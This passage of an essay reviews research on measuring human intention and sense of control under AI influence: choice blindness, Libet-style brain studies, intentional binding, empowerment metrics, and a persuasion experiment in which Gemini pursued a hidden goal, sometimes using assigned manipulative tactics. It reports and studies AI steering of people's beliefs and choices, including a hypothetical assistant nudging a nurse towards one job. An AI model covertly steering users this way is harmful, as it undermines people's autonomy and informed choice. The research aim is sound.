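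A recent objection is that many people may notice the switch but keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed them the one they hadn't chosen in eight of 30 rounds. People objected to 56 percent of the switches at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the switched pairs, they identified 84 percent. Only 7 percent of the switches went unnoticed both times.

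Ten people never objected to a switch, but they later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight switches. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People's pupils, which tend to widen in surprise, widened after a switch whether or not they said anything.

The evidence was weaker when the researchers repeated the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white pictures of faces. People objected to 60 percent of the switches, but later identified only 29 percent of the ones they had let pass. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, which may partly explain the original experiment's striking results.

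Picking out a switched pair afterwards doesn't prove that someone noticed the switch at the time. Once people know about the trick, they may remember which picture they chose and which one the computer showed, and only then see the mismatch. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their results may not fully apply to a card trick performed face to face. Their pupil measurements make it likely that people noticed something, but the switch went undetected in both checks in only a few rounds, which left little to compare with the rest.

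Under either interpretation, the explanations are a problem for anyone measuring intentions. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. So a fluent explanation may come from someone who doesn't know why she made a choice, or from someone who knows she chose something else. Researchers who study AI advice can reduce the first problem by recording choices as people make them instead of relying on their explanations. They can reduce the second by telling people that the system may make mistakes and giving them an easy way to say "I didn't choose that".

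### When does a decision begin?

Brain recordings seem to offer a way to measure intention without relying on self-report. In the best-known experiment, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to watch a clock, flex a wrist whenever they liked, and note the clock's position when they felt the urge to move. Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that comes before voluntary movements. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* recounts that people placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before it. Many took this gap to mean that the brain had decided before the person knew about it.

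Aaron Schurger and colleagues later offered a different explanation. In their model, called a leaky stochastic accumulator, activity in the brain wanders up and down at random, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. One way to write each small step, of length $h$, is

$$x_{t+h} = x_t + (I - kx_t)h + c\sqrt{h}\,\xi_t.$$

Here $x$ is the level of activity, and $I$ is a weak, steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point. The term $kx_t$ is the leak, which pulls high activity back down, and $c\sqrt{h}\,\xi_t$ is random noise.

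The readiness potential then results largely from how researchers calculate it. A single recording is too noisy, so they line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. Averaging a river's water levels before each of its floods would likewise show a smooth rise. The start of that rise wouldn't mean that a flood was already inevitable, since on many other days the water rose just as far and went down again.

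*Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* explains that, on this account, the decision to move comes only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they decided. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, Schurger (2018) explored a version with more realistic noise, in which the activity at one moment resembles the activity just before it.

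The model fits both the shape of the readiness potential and how long people wait before moving, though a good fit doesn't prove that the brain works this way. *Probing for intentions* (2025) adds that the early part of the potential doesn't reflect awareness of preparing to move. But some researchers still see this early part as preparation. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* combines the two views by suggesting that the intention itself builds up towards the threshold. Because researchers disagree about what the signal means, they can't conclude from an early readiness potential alone that someone has formed an intention.

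### Predicting which button someone will press

The readiness potential shows at most that a movement is coming. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) tried to predict which of two movements people would choose. People lay in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks changes in the blood that follow brain activity, and watched letters change every half second. Whenever they felt like it, they pressed a left or a right button, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. The researchers trained a computer program to recognize which patterns of brain activity came before left and right presses, then tested it on presses that weren't in its training data.

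Activity patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, predicted the choice with about 60 percent accuracy 7 seconds before people reported making it, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Because blood flow responds slowly to brain activity, the underlying activity may have come up to 10 seconds before the reported choice. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more detailed scanner and reached 57 percent accuracy.

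*How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?* (Lages and Jaworska, 2012) questioned whether 50 percent was the right comparison. People are bad at behaving randomly, and often switch sides after a press. Lages and Jaworska ran the same task without a scanner and trained a program to predict each press from the one before. For 12 participants selected by the same rule Soon and colleagues used, the program was right 61.6 percent of the time. With nearly all participants included, its accuracy fell to 55.4 percent, which could have been chance.

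Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, show how this can happen even when someone makes both choices equally often. For example, a person choosing between subtracting (S) and adding (A) might produce the sequence S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S. Each option appears five times, but the person switches in six of the nine choices after the first. A program that always predicts a switch gets those six right. If it guesses the first choice at random, its average accuracy over all ten choices is 65 percent.

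Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, accepted that the previous choice predicts the next one 62 to 64 percent of the time. They denied that their program had merely picked up traces of it. A short calculation shows why that explanation is demanding. If the previous choice predicts the next one 63 percent of the time, and a program reads the previous choice correctly with probability $q$, then its accuracy on the next choice is

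$$0.63q + 0.37(1 - q).$$

To reach 60 percent this way, $q$ would have to be about 0.88, far higher than these programs achieve. Soon and colleagues tested the early signals directly for traces of the previous choice and found none, but the signals did contain information about the next choice.

The signal in the scanner is probably related to the coming choice, but it predicts that choice no better than knowing which button the person pressed last. The signal may also depend on the task and the equipment. Jeay Bizot (2023) used electrical recordings and found activity a second or more before spontaneous presses, but couldn't predict which button people would choose until very close to the movement.

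Programs identify intentions more accurately when the person has already decided or is about to move. In a 2007 experiment that Lages and Jaworska also discuss, eight people chose whether to add or subtract, then waited to see the numbers. A program identified the intention they were holding with 71 percent accuracy. This is closer to measuring an intention than predicting one, and the accuracy is higher than the 64.1 percent that Lages and Jaworska achieved for this task using only previous choices.

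*Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex* (Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman, 2011) used electrodes inside the brains of patients with epilepsy, which gave much better signals than the scanner. Using 256 neurons, a program could tell activity 700 milliseconds before the moment patients reported deciding from earlier activity more than 80 percent of the time, where guessing would again have been right half the time. Detecting that a movement is coming is a different task from predicting which button someone will choose, so the result doesn't show that electrodes improved on the scanner's 60 percent. It also doesn't settle the argument about Libet, since activity that rises towards a threshold would look much like this.

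### From buttons to reasons

None of these people had a reason to prefer left over right, so a small fluctuation may be enough to decide the choice, much as it may determine the timing in Schurger's model. The nurse is weighing evenings, pay and her parents, and it is unclear whether activity before an arbitrary button press has much in common with her deliberation.

*Voluntary action as problem-solving* (2025) scanned the brains of 26 people while they solved puzzles that required planning several moves ahead. The areas that were more active when people worked out their own moves overlapped with those that earlier studies had linked to simple voluntary actions. This suggests that the earlier experiments studied something at least partly related to planning in more complex tasks. However, the study compared levels of brain activity and didn't try to identify what anyone intended.

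*The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* found that a program trained to recognise people's intentions in one context failed when the context changed. It would therefore need retraining for new situations, including those in which an assistant might influence someone. The program still worked when people chose the same action for a different reason, which makes it more robust but also limits what it can measure. A scanner that could tell that the nurse was going to choose the clinic might still not show whether she was choosing it for the evenings or for her parents, so the ambiguity found in inverse reinforcement learning would remain.

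### Urges from an electrode

Stimulating the brain can show what produces an intention, or at least part of one, while recording it shows what accompanies an intention. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* describes research in which electrical stimulation of the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the front of the brain, gave people an urge to move a particular part of the body. A stronger current in the same place made that part move.

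This is much better evidence of outside influence than a successful prediction, because the experimenter caused the urge. It also shows that a person can feel an urge as her own even when someone else caused it entirely. But an urge to move an arm falls far short of commitment in Bratman's sense, because it involves no plan, and with the weaker current people felt the urge without moving. An AI assistant uses words on a screen rather than an electrode, so experiments with words are needed to find out whether words can produce wants that feel equally personal.

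### A prediction test for human agency

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* builds on the research on prediction by asking whether human intent still matters if an outside system can predict it, and possibly affect it, before the person is aware of it. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew propose what they call a Turing-like test for agency, after Alan Turing's proposal for judging machines by whether they can pass for human. An AI system would try to predict a person's future choices from past behaviour, bodily signals such as eye movements and eventually brain activity. If its accuracy passed a threshold, which they suggest setting at 30 percent, it could "be said to preempt human agency".

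They expect the data to improve quickly. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubled about every 7.4 years until the 2010s and has since grown faster, reaching a million in animals. They extrapolate that technology to record 0.1 to 1 percent of the neurons in the human cortex may arrive by 2050. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022) predicted the animals' actions several seconds ahead.

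Better data won't repair the threshold, because 30 percent means nothing without a base rate, the accuracy that a simple rule would achieve with no special knowledge. A coin toss predicts the choice between two buttons 50 percent of the time and so passes the test easily. If the nurse takes the bus to work nine days out of ten, anyone who always says "bus" will be right 90 percent of the time. With ten equally likely options, on the other hand, 30 percent would be three times better than guessing. A fairer score compares the system's accuracy $a$ with the base rate $b$:

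$$\text{skill} = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}.$$

The score is 0 for a system that does no better than the simple rule and 1 for a perfect system. If the simple rule is a coin toss, the 60 percent accuracy that Soon and colleagues achieved gives a score of 0.2. If the rule is the one that Lages and Jaworska trained on previous presses, the score is slightly below 0.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the nurse had lost control of her choices, because people with stable values are often easy to predict. Her sister may correctly predict every time that she will refuse a job with night shifts, because the nurse has firm priorities and acts on them. Similarly, the button experiment's researchers said in a 2008 press release from the Informationsdienst Wissenschaft that they didn't know whether a person could still reverse a decision that these brain areas had prepared.

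Prediction helps a system control a person when it can predict how she would respond to each of its possible actions. If the nurse will choose the clinic 95 percent of the time whatever the assistant tells her, the assistant can predict her choice very accurately but has no influence over it. If she instead chooses the clinic 70 percent of the time after one message and 30 percent after another, the assistant can predict her choice with at most 70 percent accuracy, yet it can change her chance of choosing the clinic by 40 percentage points. Mitelut and colleagues' test would rank the first case as the greater threat to her agency.

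Their worry about systems that predict people is still reasonable, because a good model of a person can help a system find a message that works on them. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues built learned to steer players by practising against a network that predicted their moves. But the experiment measured influence by what the players did when the adversary ran the game. The researchers couldn't have worked out from the network's accuracy how far the players would go along with the adversary. To measure influence over the nurse, a researcher would have to vary what the assistant tells her and see how much her choices change.

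## How can a person's control be measured?

The nurse's control can be measured like the assistant's influence, but with the roles swapped, by estimating how different the outcome would have been if she had acted differently. Psychologists have mostly studied whether people feel in control, which is easier to measure. This feeling matters because someone who feels in control has little reason to check whether she is. But the feeling can be wrong, so a study of AI influence needs to measure it separately from actual control.

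### Where the feeling of control comes from

According to the comparator model, the brain predicts an action's result and compares the prediction with what the senses pick up. If the two match, the person feels that she caused the result. Someone who flips a switch expects light at once, so if the light comes on three seconds later, she feels less strongly that she caused it.

*Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) describes an experiment that fits this model. People moved one hand, and a pair of robotic arms turned the movement into a touch on their other palm. The touch felt stronger the more the robots delayed it or changed its direction, which suggests that the brain weakens sensations it has predicted correctly. Delays also reduce the feeling of control. When people make a sound by moving, they feel less like they caused it if it comes late.

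*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* points out that the comparison takes about a second and happens outside awareness, so people have access only to the resulting feeling. The model therefore works well for switches and keyboards but is awkward to apply to conversations. A nurse who asks an assistant for a cover letter probably predicts only that the letter will be decent, and many different letters would match that prediction.

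In 1999 the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed the theory of apparent mental causation, which applies more easily to decisions. They argued that people feel they willed an act when they thought of it just beforehand, the thought matched the act, and nothing else seemed to have caused it. If so, the feeling is an inference about causes, which people can get wrong.

To test this, they had 51 students each share a computer mouse with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. The two rested their fingertips on a board mounted on the mouse and slowly moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 small objects. About every half minute they stopped, and the student rated how much she had intended the stop, from 0 to 100 percent. She also heard occasional words, such as "swan", through headphones. On four occasions, the partner had instructions to force the cursor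 to stop on a particular object, and the student heard that object's name shortly before or after the stop.

Students rated these forced stops 52 percent intended on average, compared with 56 percent for stops where the partner let them choose. They rated forced stops as more intended when they heard the object named one or five seconds beforehand than when they heard it 30 seconds beforehand or one second afterwards. Hearing the word didn't by itself draw students to the object, since when they were free to choose, they stopped about as far from an object they had just heard named as from one they hadn't.

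The experiment is clever, but its evidence is not very strong. The partner often couldn't force the stop in time, so only 27 to 40 of the students gave usable ratings for each timing. The students also knew that someone else had a hand on the board, which gave them more reason to be unsure than people have when they act alone.

If the theory is right, an assistant could supply the thought. Suppose it mentions the hospital just before the nurse decides to apply there. She then has an earlier thought that matches her action, so she will feel that she caused it unless the assistant stands out as another possible cause. Toida also cites evidence that people feel more in control when an action is easy to choose, before they have seen any result. An assistant that made one option easier to choose might therefore steer her toward it and strengthen her sense of control at the same time, though these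 experiments didn't test that.

### Asking people whether they felt in control

The most direct way to measure the feeling of control is to have people rate how much they agree with statements such as "I caused this". This measures a judgement they make afterwards, which can differ from what they felt while acting.

The wording of the question matters a great deal, as stage magic shows. In a trick called forcing, a magician seems to offer a spectator a free choice of card but guides her towards a particular one. Experiments have found that spectators can still feel they chose freely. Toida argues that "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "nobody guided me" are three different claims. The nurse might agree with the first two and reject the third, but a single question about control would combine her answers into one number. Since an assistant usually influences the decision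 rather than the finger movement, a researcher should ask about all three.

Success also affects people's answers. In 1965 Jenkins and Ward found that people believed more strongly that they were producing a good outcome simply because it happened more often. Toida cites experiments from 2026 in which failing to reach a goal substantially reduced people's sense of agency. A nurse who ends up in a job she loves may therefore report more control than one who ends up in a job she hates, even if both had the same say.

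### Intentional binding

Many psychologists have wanted to measure control without asking people about it. The most widely used measure comes from *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002). Nine people watched a clock, as in Libet's experiment, and reported when events happened. In some rounds they timed a key press that they made whenever they liked, and in others they timed a tone. The researchers then made each key press produce a tone 250 milliseconds later and measured how far the reported times moved.

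They repeated the procedure with a magnetic pulse to the brain that made the hand twitch, and with a pulse elsewhere on the head that only made a click. The table gives the average shifts in milliseconds. A minus sign means the event seemed to happen earlier than it did when it occurred alone.

| First event | Shift in first event | Shift in tone | Change in the felt gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | +15 | −46 | −61 |
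| Twitch caused by a pulse | −27 | +31 | +58 |
| Click only | −7 | −8 | −1 |

An action and its effect seemed closer together in time when people acted voluntarily, and further apart when a pulse moved their hand for them. Haggard and colleagues called the perceived shortening of the interval intentional binding, and other researchers adopted it as a measure of the sense of agency.

The effect fades quickly as the delay between action and result grows. In a second experiment with 12 people, the tone seemed 97 milliseconds early when it reliably came 250 milliseconds after the key press, but only 11 milliseconds early when it came 650 milliseconds after. When the delay varied unpredictably, the shift was 32 milliseconds at the shortest delay and disappeared by the middle one. A researcher therefore can't learn much from binding about the nurse's control over a job application, which takes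 weeks to produce a result.

Researchers also disagree seriously about what intentional binding measures. A twitch caused by a magnetic pulse is both unintended and surprising, and Haggard and colleagues themselves suggested that surprise might explain why the events seemed to move apart. Later experiments tried to remove that difference. In 2019, Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to match what people saw and felt, and reported in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* that binding was equally strong whether or not people had acted intentionally.

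*The sense of agency in near and far space* (Kong, Vernet and Farnè, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people switched on a virtual light bulb. Sometimes they pressed the key themselves, sometimes the experimenter pushed their finger onto it, and sometimes the bulb lit on its own. A cue made the first event about equally predictable each time. People judged the delay before the light to be shorter after a key press than when the bulb lit on its own, but who pressed the key made no difference. The data favoured no difference by about nine to one for a nearby bulb and nearly four to one for a distant one. In another virtual-reality test, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, people judged the longer delays to be shorter after passive movements than after active ones, the reverse of what binding predicts.

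Many studies do find binding only after voluntary actions, as *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* notes, so intention may still contribute. But the simplest reading of the recent experiments is that binding mostly reflects how strongly people perceive one event as causing another. Kong and colleagues add that binding is an implicit measure because nobody asks participants about agency, and that researchers often infer from this, without justification, that it measures an implicit feeling of agency.

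Binding can weaken while control grows. People gain control over a task as they learn which actions work, but *Intentional binding decreases during learning* reports that binding falls during this process. Binding also concerns only the link between an action and its effect. A spectator who picks the card the magician wanted may show normal binding when she turns it over, but that would not reveal why she picked it.

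### Sharing the work with a computer

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that a little help from a computer left people's sense of agency intact, while a lot of help reduced it, even when the help got them to their goals. A study of automated air traffic control found something similar.

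Didion and colleagues studied what happens when people give a computer an instruction and it acts for them. In their second experiment, 47 people played a simple game online. In some rounds they pressed a left or right arrow key, the computer repeated the direction aloud, and a ghost moved that way to win or lose points. In others they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. The computer followed a script and did not use an AI model.

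People underestimated the gap between their key press and the computer's voice by 42 milliseconds, after a correction for each gap's actual length. They overestimated the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement by 31 milliseconds, though that could have been chance. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency for the computer's response to their command, but not for the final result.

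That conclusion is shaky because the experiment had no passive version of the task, and errors in judging time count as binding by Kong and colleagues' standard only if they differ from the errors people make in a passive version. The correction is also a problem because it makes the errors average about zero over the whole experiment, so if one gap comes out too short, the other has to come out too long. The experiment does show a difference between the gaps, but that might come from the sounds and movements involved.

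In this experiment, people's ratings of how much they had caused the ghost to move were a better guide to their actual control than their time estimates. People mostly said they had caused the move when they used the arrow keys and mostly said they hadn't when they used the space bar, even if the random move won them points. They were right, since the arrow keys decided the direction and the space bar didn't. Their time estimates were about the same in both kinds of round.

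*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) compared people steering a cursor alone, with a computer and with another person. In pairs, the cursor sat at the midpoint between the two players' positions, so neither could press a button without the other's cooperation. Binding didn't reliably differ between the three conditions. People who reported more agency showed stronger binding when their partner was human, but not when it was a computer. A study that relied on binding alone could therefore have missed a loss of control to a machine.

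*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) proposes another approach, a "disagreement angle" that a robot can calculate while a person is using it. The angle is based on the comparator model. It could be useful for a robotic arm, where the person's command has a direction, but it is hard to see an equivalent for career advice.

### Whose words are they?

Research on AI-assisted writing more often measures psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine". Ownership and agency don't always occur together. The nurse, for example, might feel fully in control of the assistant while it drafts her cover letter and still feel that the letter isn't really hers.

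In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) asked 176 people to write three documents of at least 200 words each: an email without help, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI writing coach. The AI suggested one sentence at a time, and only when the writer asked. Writers then rated their ownership of the text, responsibility for it, and personal and emotional connection to it.

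With AI help, people's sense of ownership was lower by 1.03 points for the proposal and 0.85 for the cover letter, on a seven-point scale. The work also felt about 0.9 points less demanding. The AI wrote around 30 percent of the words in the final drafts. But each kind of help was used for a different kind of document, so some of the drop in ownership may be due to the document rather than the AI. For example, people might feel less attached to a proposal than to an email even without AI help.

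A randomized comparison is more informative. Half of the writers, chosen at random, gave the AI a sample of their earlier writing, and it imitated their style. These writers felt 0.43 points more ownership than the others, even though their drafts contained about five percentage points more AI text. Giving the AI a sample may account for part of the increase, since people tend to feel they own what they have contributed to.

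These writers had not necessarily lost control of their drafts. They had asked for every suggestion and accepted it with a key press, and could have rejected it. They had contributed less of the wording but still decided what stayed in. Even so, the result is a reason not to use ownership ratings to check how much of a text a person is responsible for.

Other studies disagree about the effect of imitation. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) reports that in research by Draxler and colleagues, giving people more influence over AI-generated text increased their sense of ownership, but personalising the text did not. How much people contribute seems to affect ownership more reliably. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites evidence that ownership depends on the ratio of human to AI text, and is higher when people work suggestions into the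 text by hand. It also describes an experiment in which people felt little ownership of postcards written entirely by an AI, yet didn't credit the AI as the author. Whom people name as the author is therefore a separate measure from how much ownership they feel.

### Contingency

To measure actual control, a researcher has to compare what happens when a person acts with what happens when she doesn't. The simplest such measure is contingency, the chance of an outcome with an action minus its chance without it:

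$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action}).$$

If the nurse has a 30 percent chance of an interview when she applies to the hospital and no chance when she doesn't, the contingency is 0.3. The contingency is 0 for a pedestrian button that isn't connected to anything, however often the lights change. A negative value also means control, because the action makes the outcome less likely.

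Suppose the assistant has a button marked "Send", but submits the nurse's application within the hour whether or not she presses it. Her chance of an interview is 30 percent either way, so pressing the button has a contingency of 0. When she presses it, "Sent" appears at once, as she predicted. She had thought about sending the application, her thought matched what happened, and she could see no other cause. Both theories of agency therefore predict that she will feel in control. She may well be angry when she learns that the application would have been sent anyway.

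Conversely, people can fail to feel in control while playing a central part in causing something, as *Rethinking personhood and agency* notes. If the nurse tells the assistant to apply only for jobs with free evenings, and it does the rest while she sleeps, she may feel that she did nothing. But the assistant would have sent different applications if she had given it a different instruction.

Measuring contingency, like measuring any causal effect, requires a fair comparison, because nurses who press "Send" may be better prepared than those who don't. The researcher needs to randomly choose whose button works, or at least know how the software behaves in both cases.

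Contingency also covers only one action and one outcome at a time. It could show that the nurse has a lot of control over whether she gets the hospital job, but not that every other job has disappeared.

### Empowerment

Empowerment takes in all of a person's actions together. It is the largest possible mutual information between her actions and her later situation. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. In symbols,

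$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S') = \max_{p(a)} \big[ H(S') - H(S' \mid A) \big].$$

Here $A$ is the person's action and $S'$ is the later situation. $H(S')$ is the uncertainty about where she will end up, and $H(S' \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once an observer knows her action. The maximum is over every way she might choose among her actions.

Suppose the nurse can apply for any one of four jobs, and each application reliably leads to that job. If she is equally likely to choose any of the four, an observer starts with two bits of uncertainty about which job she will get, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of four jobs. Learning which application she made removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If all four applications led to the same job, the observer would have no uncertainty to begin with, and her empowerment would be 0.

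Empowerment depends on how reliably each option leads to its intended result, as well as on the number of options. If each application leads to the intended job 70 percent of the time and to each of the other three 10 percent of the time, empowerment falls to about 0.64 bits. She still has four options, but her choice has much less effect on which job she gets.

Empowerment can be measured without knowing what the person wants, which is partly why some researchers also use it as a goal for training assistants. But someone has to decide which situations count as different. A choice among four jobs on neighbouring wards, all with the same night shifts, scores 2 bits if each job counts as different. A choice between the clinic and a specialist career scores only 1 bit, although most people would think it the more important choice.

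Measuring control also requires deciding which actions count as available. If an assistant leaves a third job offer out of its comparison, the nurse could still accept it in principle, so a calculation based on the outside world would include the offer, while one based on what she knows would not. Using what she knows is closer to what people mean by having a choice, but it is harder because it requires a model of her knowledge as well as of the job market.

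### Giving options a value

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* proposes a measure that gives options a value instead of only counting them. Its starting point is a list of goals that would promote a person's well-being. A function $f$ scores each goal, taking into account both how worthwhile it is and how able the person is to achieve it. A person's agency at time $t$ is the sum:

$$F_t = \sum_i f(g_{i,t}).$$

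A plain sum would allow a large gain in one goal to make up for the loss of others. The paper therefore scales down every goal that has lost value. After an action $a$, the score becomes

$$K'(F_t, a) = \sum_i U_i \, f(g_{i,t+1}),$$

where $U_i$ is 1 if goal $i$ has kept or gained value, and a penalty factor $\zeta_i$ if it has lost some.

Suppose the nurse has three goals, a specialist career, free evenings and living near her parents, each worth 5. After a year with the assistant, the career is worth 12 and the others 2 each. The sum has risen from 15 to 16, which looks like progress. But if the values of goals that have lost value are multiplied by 0.2, the score is 12 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 12.8, a drop from the original 15.

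The year counts against the assistant if the factor is below 0.75 and in its favour if the factor is above 0.75. The paper doesn't specify what the factor should be, and allows a different one for each goal.

The formula also gives strange results in other cases. Each row of this table starts from 5, 5 and 5 and uses a factor of 0.2.

| Values afterwards | Plain sum | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|
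| 12, 2, 2 | 16 | 12.8 |
| 4.9, 5, 5 | 14.9 | 10.98 |
| 16, 0, 0 | 16 | 16 |

The penalty lowers the score more for a trivial dip in one goal than for the near-collapse of two, because the factor applies to a goal's whole remaining value, however little the goal has fallen. When two goals fall to zero, which is the case the penalty was meant to handle, it doesn't lower the score any further, since a fifth of zero is still zero. The penalty also applies only when a goal has fallen since the previous moment, so if the nurse's goals stay at 12, 2 and 2, the score returns to 16.

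These faults could probably be fixed by subtracting a penalty proportional to each loss and measuring losses from before the person began using the system. With a penalty of one point for every point lost, the three rows would score 10, 14.8 and 6, which is a much more sensible order. The paper presents its formula as a conceptual framework, so it may be unfair to judge the arithmetic strictly. But a developer who implemented the formula as written could end up with an assistant that scored higher by destroying a goal than by slightly reducing it.

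Deciding who sets the values is much harder. The nurse knows her own life best, but if the values are her current opinions, an assistant can change the score by changing her mind. Experts could set them instead, but they might place a high value on a specialist career for someone who never wanted one. The paper expresses the hope that AI systems will eventually make these evaluations, and suggests checking a system's actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights until they can. That would catch an assistant that kept the nurse from working at all, but the Declaration doesn't specify how to weigh her evenings against a promotion.

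The measure can also include everyone else an action affects, by adding up all their scores. This is reasonable because when the nurse takes a job, another nurse can't have it. But it requires someone to value the goals of a great many strangers.

### Four open options and only one wanted

Suppose the nurse can have any of four jobs, at a hospital, a clinic, a school or a research institute, and has no strong preference. Over several months, her assistant praises hospital work and finds small faults with the rest. By the end she wants only the hospital job. She could still get any of the four, so her empowerment is still 2 bits, and contingency hasn't changed either.

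The main weakness of measures based on options is that they can miss manipulation of what a person wants. Empowerment is a maximum over all the ways she might choose, including ways she never will. It describes what would happen if she wanted something else, so an assistant can influence what she wants without changing her empowerment.

A researcher could instead calculate the information in the choices the nurse is actually likely to make. If at first she was equally likely to pick any of the four jobs, the result is also 2 bits. If she would now pick the hospital 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent, it is about 0.24 bits. The fall shows that something has happened to her, but it would be the same if she had thought hard and worked out what she wanted. Someone with firm values would score low from the start, without having lost any control.

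The agency function alone does no better. If experts set the values of her goals, her change of mind may not affect the score. If she sets them, the score may drop, but it would also drop for a change she had good reason to make.

A useful study therefore has to measure her wants as well as her options. The researcher could reuse the randomised design for measuring intentions, in which the control group sees a plain list of vacancies and both groups rank the jobs before and after. Both groups would also rate whether they decided, whether they could have chosen differently and whether anything guided them. To test control directly, the researcher could add a simulated job search in which the software ignores a random fifth of each nurse's instructions and does something else. If the nurses feel equally in control when the software ignores their instructions, their ratings aren't evidence that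 they were in control the rest of the time.

The results would probably look something like this:

| What happened | Felt control | Contingency | Empowerment | Wants, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "Send" button does nothing | High | 0 | 0 bits | Unchanged |
| The assistant carries out her instructions overnight | Perhaps low | High | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| It steers her towards the hospital | High | High | 2 bits | Changed |
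| It tells her something true and important about the hospital | High | High | 2 bits | Changed |

When people rate their control highly but contingency is near zero, they feel in control without having it. Neither the ratings alone nor a survey of what people want would detect this. When people's options remain open but their wants have been altered, contingency and empowerment stay steady while their rankings shift in a way the control group's don't. Either finding could mislead on its own, because rankings could also shift when a job disappears, and steady contingency and empowerment don't show whether wants have changed.

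The last two rows are identical because none of these measures depends on how the assistant changed the nurse's mind. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher could tell each nurse what the assistant had left out and what its training had rewarded, then ask her to rank the four jobs again.

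## How far do AI systems change what people believe, choose and do?

One conversation with an AI system can get a large share of people to switch from one option to another. The effect is much smaller when the system has to wait for a chance to raise the subject, and most of it fades within months. The experiments mostly measure how much people changed, so it is harder to tell how much of this influence is manipulation.

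### Nine experiments on policy, money and health

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people. They ran one experiment for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

Each person began by giving a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, the view was about a national issue, such as high-speed rail in the UK. In finance, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one of which worked better but had worse or less certain side effects.

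The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The control group read information cards that mostly favoured one side. The other two groups chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In the explicit steering group, the researchers told Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics. In the non-explicit steering group, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

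Afterwards, people gave their view again and received two offers. The first was to commit in principle, such as by signing a petition or agreeing to speak to an adviser. The second was to give up part of their bonus for a donation or a supply of the supplement, or to invest an extra bonus in the strategy they had just chosen. The charities, funds and supplements didn't exist, but people learned this only at the end.

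The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone who started out opposed to the promoted position crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted it as strengthened if someone who started out neutral or already in favor moved at least half of the remaining distance to the promoted end.

They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening. Among people who had initially favoured the other fund, 35 percent of the card readers moved most of their money to the promoted one, giving odds of 0.54. With explicit steering, 65 percent did so, giving odds of 1.87. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 3.44, although the share of people who switched did not quite double.

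In this table, the first number in each pair is for explicit steering and the second is for non-explicit steering. A value of 1 means no difference from the cards, and bold marks differences that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | **1.46** / **1.39** | **4.76** / **3.53** | 1.04 / **0.73** |
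| Flipped belief | **2.10** / **1.83** | **3.44** / **3.05** | **1.42** / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | **1.34** / **1.25** | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money | 1.25 / 1.25 | **1.52** / **1.38** | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Gemini generally changed beliefs more than actions, which is consistent with research on intentions and behaviour. In the policy experiments, 34 percent of people who read the cards signed a petition for the promoted side, compared with 40 percent of people in the explicit steering group. In finance, the share who invested their extra bonus rose from 52 to 62 percent. Investing the bonus shows that people had confidence in their strategy, which isn't quite the same as following Gemini's advice.

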